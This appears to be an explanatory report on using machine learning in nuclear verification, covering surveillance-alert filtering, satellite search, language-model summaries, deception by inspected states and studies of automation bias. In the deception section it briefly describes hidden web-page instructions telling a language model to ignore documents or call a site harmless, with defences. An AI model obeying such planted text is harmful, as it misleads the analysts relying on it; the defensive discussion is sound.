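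If there are still too many alerts to check, inspectors can work through them in order of score. In 100 hours they could check the top 12,000, which would contain about 95 of the 100 images of interest. Checking 12,000 alerts in random order would find only about 24. However, checking only the top-ranked alerts has the same effect as raising the threshold, and this effective threshold changes with the workload. In a busy month, more low-scoring alerts go unchecked, so an operator could hide a movement by scheduling a week of crane work around it to trigger many other alerts.

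Inspectors can make this harder by reserving some time for a random selection of lower-ranked alerts. If they spent 10 of the 100 hours this way, they would have little more than a one in ten chance of finding another image of interest. The main benefit is that the operator can't know which alerts inspectors will open.

Inspectors could open all 50,094 alerts in 100 hours if they spent about seven seconds on each. If they overlooked a fifth of the images of interest at that speed, they would find 79, fewer than at the higher threshold, even though every alert would be recorded as checked.

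The software could also set aside movements that match the operator's declarations. This would remove much routine work, but a state could hide the movement of an undeclared cask by moving it with a declared one. Inspectors should still count the casks in the matched footage and closely check a random selection of it. Alternatively, a second program could screen the first one's alerts, but if each program catches 95 per cent of undeclared movements and their errors are independent, together they would catch only about 90 per cent.

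Inspectors can safely postpone the work only for a while. The IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect a diversion of spent fuel within three months, so with a longer backlog inspectors could find a diversion too late, even if they eventually open every alert. Wolfart and colleagues noted that a growing number of facilities need their footage analysed almost in real time. Extra staff would solve the problem, but covering the missing 317 hours would take one person about two months for each million images, and new inspectors need training.

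Retraining the software on its own false alarms is a more lasting improvement. If it halved the false alarms at the lower threshold without losing any detections, checking would take 209 hours instead of 417. But inspectors could label hundreds of covered trailers as harmless and so train the software to ignore a disguise that a state might use. They should repeat the seeded tests after each retraining and include covered loads among the seeds.

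## Searching satellite images and open sources

The IAEA already uses machine learning to search satellite images and scientific publications, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*. Analysts who search a whole country for undeclared sites can't calculate what share they have found, because nobody knows how many exist. Searches of published text have the same problem, since the one revealing document may be a conference paper in a language that nobody on the team reads. By contrast, an inspector reviewing footage of a spent-fuel pool knows where the fuel is and how many casks the operator has declared.

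### Searching a wide area for known objects

Software for wide-area search cuts satellite images into small tiles and scores each one by how closely it resembles examples of the object being sought. The tiles overlap, so a real site usually produces several high scores close together, while a chance resemblance often produces only one. The program groups neighbouring high scores into candidate sites, ranks them and shows them to an analyst.

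The tiles have to be grouped because there are so many of them. Even without overlaps, a region of 90,000 square kilometres contains about 1.4 million tiles that are each 250 metres across. A program that wrongly marked 1 per cent of them would raise about 14,000 false alarms in a region that might hold a dozen sites.

In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri measured how much time this method saves. They first had three students search an area of south-eastern China by eye. The students had hundreds of hours of practice with satellite pictures but knew nothing about missile sites, which typically have four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post. After a one-hour briefing, each student took between 40 and 80 hours, with an average of 60 according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wanted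 AI That Can Spy*.

Four novices with no experience of image analysis then reviewed only the candidates from a neural network. The network and the grouping step had reduced the area to examine by a factor of about 660. Marcum and colleagues report that the novices finished in an average of 42 minutes, about 81 times faster than a search by eye over the same 88,640 square kilometres. Both groups scored about 90 per cent on a measure called F1:

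F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of reported sites that are real and *R* is the share of real sites that the searcher reports.

The time saving is large enough to be convincing, but the accuracy figure is less informative. The area contained only 16 known sites by the end of the study. A searcher who found 13 of them with no false alarms would score 90 per cent, and one who found all 16 but raised four false alarms would score 89. A verifier would much prefer the four false alarms to the three misses.

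The network's accuracy of 98.2 per cent is also easy to misread. It was measured on labelled pictures, one in five of which showed a missile site, and sites are far rarer in the countryside. The 42 minutes do not include the work of collecting and labelling the examples.

The team had only 94 Chinese sites outside the search area to train on. They made nearly 900,000 training images from these by rotating, mirroring and shifting the pictures and copying them in black and white. This teaches a network to recognise a familiar site from any angle but adds no new kinds of site. One site in the search area had its launch pads in a semicircle, unlike any other Chinese site in the collection, and all three students recognised it.

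That site and one other were missing from the public list of 14 that the team started with. After the students found them, the team scored everyone against the longer list of 16, so a seventeenth site that everybody overlooked would not have lowered anyone's score. A later study, *Broad area search and detection of surface to air missile sites*, reduced errors in the same area by combining detections of a site's separate components, but it also used the list of 16.

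Most public results from 2025 and 2026 are demonstrations that don't report how much the software missed. In February 2026 MizarVision, a Chinese company, began publishing AI-labeled commercial satellite pictures of American forces in the Middle East. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* reports that the labels identified aircraft by type, including seven E-3 radar planes at one Saudi base. The software did in minutes what had once taken intelligence agencies hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*.

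These pictures are good evidence of speed but weak evidence of accuracy, because neither account compares the labels with an independent count. The task was also easier than finding an undeclared nuclear site, because the company knew which bases to photograph and developers can collect thousands of pictures of parked aircraft for training.

### Detecting change at a known site

At a site analysts already know, software compares each new picture with earlier ones. Cloud and darkness interrupt ordinary photography, so analysts also use synthetic aperture radar (SAR). A radar satellite sends microwave pulses to the ground and records the strength of each echo and its phase, which depends on the distance to the ground. The surface has probably not moved if the phase pattern stays the same between two passes, but something has disturbed it if the pattern breaks up.

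Comparing satellite radar images of the same ground over time can reveal that vehicles crossed a field even if no satellite photographed them. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) shows radar traces of military vehicles near a base at Yelnya, Russia, before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. It also reports that the IAEA uses a series of such images to look for undisclosed activity at nuclear facilities. However, rain, snow or ploughing can also disturb the ground.

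To interpret a change, an analyst needs to know what is normal at the site. The Loop's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* examines images of Gadzhiyevo, a Russian submarine base. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's invasion of Ukraine began, a radar image suggested that only two submarines were still in port. A program could have counted them. The count was significant because departures this large had usually happened only during nuclear exercises. Even so, the submarines might have left to prepare for an attack, send a signal or avoid being attacked in harbour.

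Analysts also decide where to look. In 2021, independent researchers found 320 new missile silos in China. Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that his team and others had spent years following clues in Chinese state media. They also knew what to look for. An American Minuteman silo is about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres wide, so digging one leaves about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. Silo designs are similar across countries, and builders usually choose remote places. An analyst who knows this can give the software a much smaller area to search and better examples.

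Analysts can use background knowledge to connect a visible change to something that satellites cannot see. The Federation of American Scientists' *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* presents new pictures of security fencing around 22 aircraft shelters at RAF Lakenheath, an air base in England. Software could have marked the fences, but the analysts could link the construction to NATO's nuclear mission because they knew that shelters of this kind can have vaults for nuclear weapons under the floor.

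Even careful study of satellite images leaves some questions unanswered. Arms Control Today recounts that independent analysts found China had expanded a plant at Pingtong that makes warhead components and assembles warheads. It also cites an American intelligence estimate that China was producing warheads more slowly than in previous years. Both can be true, because a plant may expand to replace old equipment, improve safety or prepare for production that hasn't started. An analyst who reported only the construction could easily mislead readers about output.

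### Monitoring nuclear forces without inspectors

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, relied on data exchanges, satellites and up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Russia suspended participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Morić and Korda wrote their proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, an independent research organisation, shortly before the treaty expired. They want both countries to keep the treaty's limits and resume exchanging data, but to replace inspections with "cooperative technical means", in which each country deliberately shows its forces to the other's satellites.

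| Item | How satellites would check it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | The host opens chosen silos during a satellite pass | A cover or inflatable could make a silo look loaded or empty |
| Heavy bombers | Radar software counts them; an optical satellite reads codes painted on them | Cloud delays the reading of codes |
| Mobile launchers | The host displays marked launchers at their base | The host may have others elsewhere |
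| Warheads on a missile | The host uncovers the missile's front section | Decoys look the same, so the count is only an upper limit |
| Warheads in storage | Radar software looks for signs of traffic | A small transfer may escape notice |

Software has the largest role in counting bombers and watching storage sites. At an air base, a program would find aircraft in radar images, classify them and count those covered by the agreement. When the sky cleared, it would direct a sharper optical satellite to photograph the identifying codes on the bombers. Remote inspectors would check whether each bomber was where its owner had declared it. The codes would help because some aircraft differ only in small details. For example, a nuclear-capable B-52 has a fin that the conventional version lacks, but the fin is about 30 centimetres long, the size of a single pixel in the best ordinary commercial images.

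The host could make storage sites easier for the software to monitor. It could cover access roads with compacted sand, which holds tracks well, or lay metal chains across them so that a passing lorry would shift the chains. Concrete blocks in front of the gates would force the host to bring in heavy equipment before moving any weapons, giving satellites more time to detect the activity. The software would alert a remote inspector to unusual disturbances.

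Satellites can miss work done between passes. Loading a large Russian SS-18 missile takes about 12 hours, so satellites must pass more often than that to be sure of seeing it. Image resolution also limits what analysts can identify. In a commercial image of an open submarine hatch, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the bumps inside were missile canisters or protective seals. They think government satellites, whose images are about three times as sharp, could probably settle such questions for silos.

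Morić and Korda's best evidence is an American assessment of January 2025. Almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not carried out any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. This shows that a government can detect a large build-up without inspections. It is weaker evidence for what commercial images and AI can do, because the department could also draw on secret satellites, intercepted communications and human sources. Morić and Korda offer example images for the AI but no measured error rates.

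They accept that a state could hide a few weapons. Hidden weapons matter more when arsenals are smaller. They put Russia's deployed warheads at 1,718 and America's at 1,770, so 50 hidden warheads would add about 3 per cent to either force. If a future treaty reduced each side to 200, the same 50 would add 25 per cent. The proposal is therefore better suited to preventing a rapid build-up than to verifying deep cuts.

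The need for cooperation is a more immediate difficulty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) reports that when Russia suspended New START, it argued that arms control could not be separated from the war in Ukraine. In 2025 President Putin offered to keep the numerical limits for a year and said no negotiations were necessary, but the two governments would have to negotiate over silo doors, painted codes and satellite passes. Morić and Korda argue that an informal agreement without foreign inspectors would be easier to reach than a new treaty, and that a refusal to cooperate would itself be a warning.

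Another objection is that information collected for verification can also help an enemy choose targets. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls this the transparency-security trade-off and considers how AI and advanced satellites might change it. According to IBTimes UK, American intelligence officials concluded that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using data like the MizarVision pictures to plan missile and drone strikes.

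Morić and Korda would let the host hide a mobile launcher's markings when it leaves on patrol, and they point out that satellites cannot see how a warhead is built. This addresses the worry about revealing warhead designs better than the worry about helping an enemy target launchers. A mobile launcher survives a war by being hard to find, and regular displays at its base would show an enemy when it was there.

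One advantage of the proposal is that commercial satellites would let governments publish evidence of a violation without exposing their secret satellites. But in April 2026 the American government asked companies to withhold pictures of the Middle East, and Planet Labs, a large American provider, restricted access to images taken since 9 March. An agreement that relied on one country's companies would give that country's government influence over what everyone else could check.

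Little has been published so far in direct response to the AI part of the proposal, but the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and advocacy group, is working on the same question. Its page *Sara Al-Sayed* describes a fellow's research on how biased training data might distort the interpretation of images of strategic weapons. If a program had learned mainly from pictures of Russian bombers, for example, it might count Russia's forces more reliably than America's, and Russia would have good reason to reject its results. The group also scheduled an online discussion for 26 October 2026, *Opportunities & Risks of AI-driven Satellite Computer Vision for Nuclear Weapons Monitoring* (2026). A trial at a few air bases, with the host keeping a true count, would provide the missing error rates with little political difficulty.

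### Retrieving documents and summarising them

Analysts used software to organise published text long before they had language models. Holden and Holliday's *Monitoring Arms Control Compliance With Web Intelligence* describes a system that Sandia National Laboratories built with the company Recorded Future. It extracted dates and events from websites in several languages and linked related reports. The team tested it on disease outbreaks, as stand-ins for a violation of a chemical or biological weapons treaty. They found that the first reports of a bird flu outbreak in China had appeared on social media, and the system could roughly estimate how deadly the disease was. Because the team already knew which outbreaks to study, the trial showed that software can follow a known event but did not show that it can pick one out from thousands of ordinary reports.

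A retrieval program ranks documents by how well they match an analyst's question. The analyst reads the originals and can see who wrote each one, when, and what reservations the writer expressed. Reading an irrelevant document wastes a few minutes, but a relevant one that ranks 400th will probably go unread. To look for documents missed this way, the analyst can reword the question or search in another language.

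A language model can summarize a hundred retrieved documents in a page. This saves much more reading than retrieval alone, and the summary may connect a Russian tender to a Chinese journal article when no single analyst would have read both. However, the summary omits anything the retrieval step missed and can add new errors. The model may change "plans to build" to "has built", confuse two institutes with similar names or treat five copies of one news story as five sources. It may also leave out the one document that contradicts the rest, and a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell that it is missing.

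Summaries are therefore useful for deciding what to read or getting the gist of a foreign text, but they can't replace the originals as evidence. Even if a model extracts every fact as accurately as the models in the *AutoAnalysis* audit did, a single invented link between two accurate facts can change the meaning of an assessment.

### How an unsupported sentence gets into an assessment

In this invented example, an analyst asks a language model about an engineering institute. The model retrieves an invitation to bid for two vacuum furnaces, a newspaper story about the institute's new workshop, and a paper by one of its engineers on the heat treatment of high-strength steel. It produces this sentence: "The institute has installed two vacuum furnaces in its new workshop to treat steel for centrifuges."

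A cautious analyst changes "has installed" to "may have installed" in a draft assessment. An editor shortening the draft changes it back. A month later, a colleague finds the finished assessment in the office's files and cites it as a separate source. The office now appears to have two sources for a statement that none of the original documents supports.

To trace the sentence, the analyst splits it into separate claims and looks for a passage that supports each one.

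| Claim | What the analyst finds | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The institute has two new vacuum furnaces | An invitation to bid, but no record of a purchase | "Invited bids for two furnaces" |
| They are in the new workshop | A story about the workshop with no mention of furnaces | Delete |
| They treat high-strength steel | A paper on the subject with no mention of these furnaces | Describe the paper separately |
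| The steel is for centrifuges | Nothing | Label as a hypothesis or delete |

The corrected version has less impact, but it leads the analyst to a useful next question, whether anybody delivered the furnaces. It also keeps the centrifuge theory open without presenting it as a finding.

The analyst should trace a repeated story back to its earliest version and check for later corrections. When large numbers of pigs died near Shanghai during the bird flu outbreak, people first suspected a connection, but the Chinese authorities soon concluded that bird flu was not the cause. An assessment from the first few days could have cited a real article linking the two and still needed correcting a week later.

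Tracing 200 factual claims in an assessment to their sources takes ten hours if each claim takes three minutes. Analysts can start with the claims that would change the conclusion if they were false. Software can find the likely passage and check that a quotation matches the original word for word. A second language model can look for claims with weak support, though it may make the same errors as the first. The checking should come after the last edit, because an edit can remove a warning, as happened in the example.

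Tracing claims to their sources shows which claims have none, but not whether the search missed a relevant document or whether a source was written to deceive.

### Deception by the inspected party

A state that wants to mislead verifiers can hide real activity, display false activity or plant false material in the sources that analysts read. Software and analysts detect different signs of deception, so each can catch deceptions that the other misses.

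Camouflage hides objects under netting or paint, or inside ordinary-looking buildings. Software is better at finding faint physical traces, because it can compare radar images from hundreds of dates and detect that the ground near a supposedly disused shed keeps shifting. It can also calculate when no satellite is overhead and prioritise changes that appear after those gaps. An analyst is better at noticing surroundings that don't fit a building's apparent purpose, such as two fences, a guard post and a new power line at a farm building. Camouflage works best for small programmes, because larger ones need more of this infrastructure.

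Most detection programs identify objects by appearance, which makes them vulnerable to decoys. A program trained to recognise launchers may count a convincing inflatable as a launcher, and a person who sees only the same picture may make the same mistake. A series of pictures taken over time is more helpful, because a real launcher leaves tracks, needs fuel and maintenance, and attracts other vehicles. Software can search months of images for these signs, and an analyst who knows how missile units work can tell whether the activity looks right.

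An opponent can also design deception to fool the software in particular. Small changes to an object's appearance can make a neural network mislabel it, even though a person would still recognise it at once. *The emerging AI battlespace* (Jingjie He, 2026) examines such threats to satellite analysis and urges users to be more sceptical of AI because it does not understand the world as people do. An analyst may catch this kind of deception, but only if the filter hasn't already discarded the image.

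Fabricated satellite images became common during the 2026 war with Iran. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) describes a picture in an Iranian newspaper supposedly showing a wrecked American base in Qatar. Somebody had used AI to alter an older image of a base in Bahrain. Researchers noticed that a row of parked cars was in exactly the same position in both images. Another fake supposedly showed an air strike on an aircraft painted on the ground as a decoy. An analyst spotted meaningless coordinates in the image, and an automatic check found an invisible watermark from Google's AI.

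Software is better at searching an archive for the original of an altered picture and at detecting watermarks. But a forger can use a tool that adds no watermark, so the absence of one doesn't show that a picture is real. Analysts are better at noticing details that make no physical or military sense, though this advantage will shrink as forgeries improve. The most reliable check is a new picture from a satellite whose operator the verifier trusts. When images of a burning passenger terminal at Niamey airport in Niger spread online, the satellite company Vantor used its own pictures to help show that the images were fake. Verifiers should therefore record how each image reached them and give little weight to any they can't trace to a provider.

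Planted text is harder to check than a faked image because there is often no equivalent of taking a new photograph to compare it with. A state could place a false article in a local newspaper and let other sites repeat it, so that a program counts one source as many. Software can find the copied passages and show whether all the versions appeared within a few hours. An analyst can ask how the supposed author would know the facts, who benefits from the story, and whether any institute it names does that kind of work.

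Text can also contain instructions for a language model to ignore certain documents or describe a site as harmless, perhaps hidden in a part of a web page that readers never see. An analyst reading the page would miss hidden instructions, but a program can look for them by comparing the visible text with everything that reaches the model. Developers should also prevent the model that reads outside documents from deleting files or changing search settings, so that a planted instruction can spoil one summary without affecting the search.

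Having a person approve the result does not remove these risks. In a study of nuclear command and control, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) warned that human control may not be enough when AI can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. An analyst who receives only a summary of forged documents is no better placed to judge them than the model that wrote the summary. Analysts need access to the original files, a record of what the software discarded and enough time to request another image.

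## How analysts respond when the machine is wrong

Access to the original files helps only if analysts use it to check the software's output. People can rely on software too much or too little. Over-reliance, or automation bias, can happen even when the user has contradictory information, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). Under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, means rejecting output that would have improved the result.

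### Searching for letters with unreliable help

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran the experiments closest to safeguards work, studying what happens when image-recognition software gives its user a wrong answer. They began with a search task that needs no expertise. Each picture showed ten grey letters on a cloudy background. The target was a T with its crossbar exactly centred. The other letters, which the team called Ls, had the crossbar slightly to one side. Participants looked at 120 pictures, 72 of which contained a T, and clicked a button to say whether one was there. They received no feedback on their answers.

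In most of the experiments, a blue box marked the letter that a program had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers actually placed the boxes themselves to control how often the boxes were wrong. A box around an L was a false alarm, and a T without a box was a miss. Some pictures had both errors. The researchers told participants that the boxes might not always be accurate.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and earned two dollars each. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, analysed the answers of 37 people who searched without boxes, 208 who had simulated software that was between 50 and 95 per cent accurate, and 1,190 in three follow-up experiments. An earlier paper for the IAEA's 2022 safeguards symposium, *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision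 Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, gives the results without help. People classified 79 per cent of the pictures correctly: 72 per cent of those with a T and 90 per cent of those without. (The 2024 paper has slightly higher figures, 80 per cent overall and 74 per cent for pictures with a T.)

The next table shows how people did with the boxes.

| Accuracy of the simulated software | Pictures people classified correctly | False alarms they rejected | Unmarked Ts they found |
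|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% |

Imperfect software helped on average. People scored 87 per cent even when the software was right half the time, and 97 per cent when it was right 95 per cent of the time. Users can reject a wrong box in a moment, and a correct one saves them from searching ten letters.

The benefit of poor software is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The 208 people who used the boxes had a "master" qualification, which Mechanical Turk gives to its most reliable workers, but the 37 who searched alone did not need one. In the follow-up experiments, which were also open to ordinary workers, participants scored between 80 and 91 per cent with software that was 70 per cent accurate, and between 91 and 95 per cent with software that was 90 per cent accurate. The evidence that good software helps is therefore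 much stronger.

### Better software and the errors that remain

People caught a smaller share of the software's errors when it made fewer of them. As its accuracy rose from 80 to 90 per cent, the share of unmarked Ts that they found fell from 67 to 52 per cent. People working without software found 72 per cent.

The more accurate software is still preferable because it led to fewer missed targets. At 80 per cent accuracy, each participant saw eight pictures with an unmarked T and no box, and overlooked between two and three of them. At 90 per cent, each participant saw only four such pictures and overlooked about two. Because participants missed about half of the targets in these four pictures, a manager could not count on people to catch the better software's remaining errors.

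The decline is less clear in the follow-up experiments. In one, the software's errors were all misses for some participants and all false alarms for others. As the software's accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent, the share of misses that people caught fell from 48 to 37 per cent and the share of false alarms they caught fell from 78 to 64 per cent, but these declines could be due to chance. In the last experiment, people caught more false alarms with the better software. Each person saw only a few errors when accuracy was high, so the averages are unstable. Matzen and colleagues suggest that ordinary workers accepted so many errors from the start that their performance had less room to fall.

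Participants also estimated how accurate the software had been. Among those whose software was right half the time, people who overestimated its accuracy were right on 67 per cent of the pictures it got wrong, compared with 85 per cent for people who estimated its accuracy correctly. Overconfidence in the software may have made people careless, or people who noticed few of its errors may have concluded that it made few.

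### Why misses are harder to notice than false alarms

Participants caught more false alarms than misses in every experiment with boxes. They could reject a false alarm by looking at one boxed letter, but finding a miss required searching the whole picture without knowing whether there was anything to find. Even people who searched every picture themselves overlooked more than a quarter of the Ts. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) found that, compared with unaided search, misses lowered people's accuracy at every level of software accuracy, while false alarms did so only when the software was at its most accurate.

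Response times suggest that people make the two mistakes for different reasons. Participants who wrongly accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who rejected it, so they probably hadn't looked carefully inside the box. Participants who overlooked a miss generally took about as long as those who found it, apparently because many of them had searched and failed. Telling analysts to slow down may therefore help with false alarms more than with misses.

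The same difference probably applies to language models' summaries, in which an unsupported sentence is easier to catch than an omitted document.

### Cooling towers, novices and experts

The Sandia team then tried a task closer to an analyst's job. Participants looked at photographs and decided whether each showed a hyperboloid cooling tower, the tall, curved kind found at many power stations. Other photographs showed chimneys, windmills or plumes of steam. The simulated software was 80 per cent accurate.

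The first results, from online workers, were worse than those for the letters. Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2021) reported in *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML* that the workers became less accurate with the software's help on photographs without a cooling tower. The team suspected that many of the workers didn't know exactly what counted as a cooling tower, so it gave the same task to a small number of nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia.

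Correct boxes helped both groups and helped the novices most. But when the software missed something or raised a false alarm, novices who used it did worse than novices without it, while experts did about as well as they had without help. A novice can see a broad chimney inside the box and still not know whether to reject the box. Novices also relied on the software more than experts did for the hardest photographs, according to *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, the project's final report by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues.

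The study had so few experts that it could easily have missed some harm to them. A safeguards analyst who specializes in enrichment plants may also be close to a novice when looking at a reprocessing plant or unfamiliar equipment. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (Divis, Howell and colleagues, 2022) found different patterns in the two tasks and concluded that developers should test software in the setting where people will use it.

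Other features of the experiments limit what verifiers can infer from them. Online workers had little reason to try hard, and the researchers excluded 21 of the 57 in the first experiment for clicking at random. The researchers also chose where the simulated errors occurred, so those pictures were no harder than the rest. Real software tends to fail on dark or cluttered images, which people find difficult too. Finally, 60 per cent of the letter pictures contained a target, while a verifier might see one violation among hundreds of thousands of images.

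### Should verifiers prefer false alarms?

Gastelum and colleagues advise developers to lower the alert threshold, accepting more false alarms so that the software misses less. False alarms are easier to spot than misses, and they usually go to a colleague or senior analyst who can dismiss them, whereas a miss produces no alert for anyone to review.

The low base rate in verification complicates this advice. In the letter experiment, 56 of the 72 boxes marked a real T when the software was 80 per cent accurate, and 32 did when it was 50 per cent accurate. In the earlier example of a million surveillance images, one alert in 106 is real at the higher threshold and one in 506 at the lower. The Sandia experiments don't show how people respond to boxes that are wrong more than 99 times in 100.

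Other research suggests that people search less well in these conditions. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in images resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. Matzen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people monitored a system while doing another task. Software prone to false alarms hurt their performance more than software prone to misses, because they had to stop and check each alert. They also made more mistakes on the alerts that were real.

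A small loss of attention could cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. In the surveillance example, the software marks 95 of the 100 images of interest at the higher threshold and 99 at the lower. An inspector who recognises 90 per cent of the marked images will find between 85 and 86 at the higher threshold. To find as many at the lower threshold, the inspector must recognise at least 86.4 per cent while reviewing 40,000 more false alarms. Below that rate, the inspectorate will spend 333 more hours on review and find fewer images of interest.

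The letter experiments may understate the case for Sandia's advice, because their participants saw every picture and so had some chance of finding an unmarked T. Inspectors who open only the alerts have no chance of finding something the software failed to flag. The advice is easiest to follow where an analyst looks at every image anyway, as in a second search of satellite pictures of a sensitive site, because a few extra boxes add little work. Before lowering the threshold for filtered footage, an inspectorate should test inspectors on realistic numbers of false alarms.

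### Over-reliance among professionals

Wrong advice from a machine can mislead professionals too. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) collected evidence from medicine, aviation and defence for nuclear safety reviewers. In one randomised study, clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Accurate AI raised their accuracy by between 2.9 and 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. At those rates, using AI would lower average accuracy if its advice were biased in more than about 20 to 28 per cent of cases. A state that learned to fool a verifier's software could choose the cases in which analysts received biased advice.

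In a study of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, trainee doctors' accuracy fell from 57 to 48 per cent when researchers made the software give wrong answers. Across several other studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases after seeing the software's advice. Stein also reports that experts are generally less prone to such mistakes than novices but still make them, so the Sandia experts' apparent immunity may not hold up in a larger trial.

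The evidence on language models is more encouraging, though narrower. In a randomised trial that used a chest-pain scenario rather than real patients, doctors' accuracy rose after they consulted GPT-4, from 47 to 65 per cent for one type of patient and from 63 to 80 per cent for another. These averages don't show how often the doctors accepted GPT-4's mistakes. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models make fewer errors. If the pattern in the letter experiment holds for text, users will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

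People are also poor at predicting how they will behave. Pilots in one study said they wouldn't shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but did so in a flight simulator. Managers therefore can't assume that analysts who promise to check everything will do so. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system classified them as threats, killing three people. A later analysis partly blamed training that put too little emphasis on checking the system's classifications.

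The largest experiment on automation bias in national-security decisions, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), gave 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries an identification task with advice from either a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew most. The experiment compared different people, so it doesn't prove that learning about AI changes anyone's behaviour. But managers still have a reason to test staff after a short introductory course, in case they have gone from trusting AI too little to trusting it too much.

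A later experiment, in May 2025, compared 236 cadets at the West Point military academy with 702 members of the public. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce over-reliance, but that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the American military. Cadets also differ from the public in age and in how they were selected, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

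### Under-reliance

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion in 2015. Participants watched forecasts being made by a statistical model, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. In later experiments, the researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

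Nearly all alerts from verification software are false, so analysts will see it make many mistakes. An analyst who has dismissed hundreds of false alerts may conclude that the software is useless, although it could still be finding most of the images that matter. Experienced analysts may be especially reluctant to follow software if they expect to be held responsible for the outcome.

A person can both under-rely and over-rely on software. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. But they also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in the experiment let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases along with its prediction. A verifier who copied that policy would still need to check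 some of the confident cases, in case a state had deceived the software.

### Countermeasures

Analysts can record their own answer before they see the machine's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and several other ways of making people think first with about 200 participants. As a group, the methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants disliked the ones that worked best. Clinicians in the studies that Stein reviewed answered before seeing the advice and still changed some correct answers to wrong ones, but a record of first answers lets a supervisor count such changes. With filtered footage, the alert itself reveals the machine's answer, so the method works only if inspectors also receive some images the machine did not flag and can't tell which are which.

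Showing the software's confidence gave mixed results. *Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making*, another Sandia search experiment by Jones, Trumbo and colleagues, found that random confidence values probably harmed performance, while other values were probably better than none for keeping people accurate over time. Values that matched the software's real accuracy were no more helpful than values that were too high or too low. In *Beyond Accuracy*, by contrast, people did better when the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Both results make sense if users mainly need to know which answers are more doubtful, rather than the exact probability of an error. But the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows that people try less hard when the software's confidence is high.

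Explanations did little to protect people from wrong advice. In the study of clinicians in 13 states, biased AI lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 points without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations may even do harm. Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, asked 14 people to judge whether short extracts contained classified information. When a program wrongly labelled a classified extract as unclassified and listed the terms behind its decision, accuracy fell by 25 per cent compared with no suggestion. A wrong label without a list caused no significant drop. But the two kinds of label supposedly came from different types of program, so the list may not be the only cause.

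In a second experiment, seven reviewers read whole documents of up to 113 pages and could click on a rule to see the passage that had triggered it. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and saved 42 per cent of their time. Wrong suggestions had no clear effect, but seven people are too few to rule out a large one. It is still sensible in verification to link explanations to the relevant passage, because this makes checking quicker.

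The effect of a warning depended on its wording. Matzen and colleagues gave groups of participants different final instructions. The table averages their results across software that was 70, 80 and 90 per cent accurate.

| Final instruction | Misses caught | False alarms caught |
|---|---|---|
| Classify all pictures correctly | 26% | 43% |
| Pictures with a T matter most | 31% | 49% |
| Pictures without a T matter most | 42% | 57% |
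| Watch for any software error | 37% | 59% |
| Watch for false alarms | 29% | 47% |
| Watch for misses | 31% | 43% |

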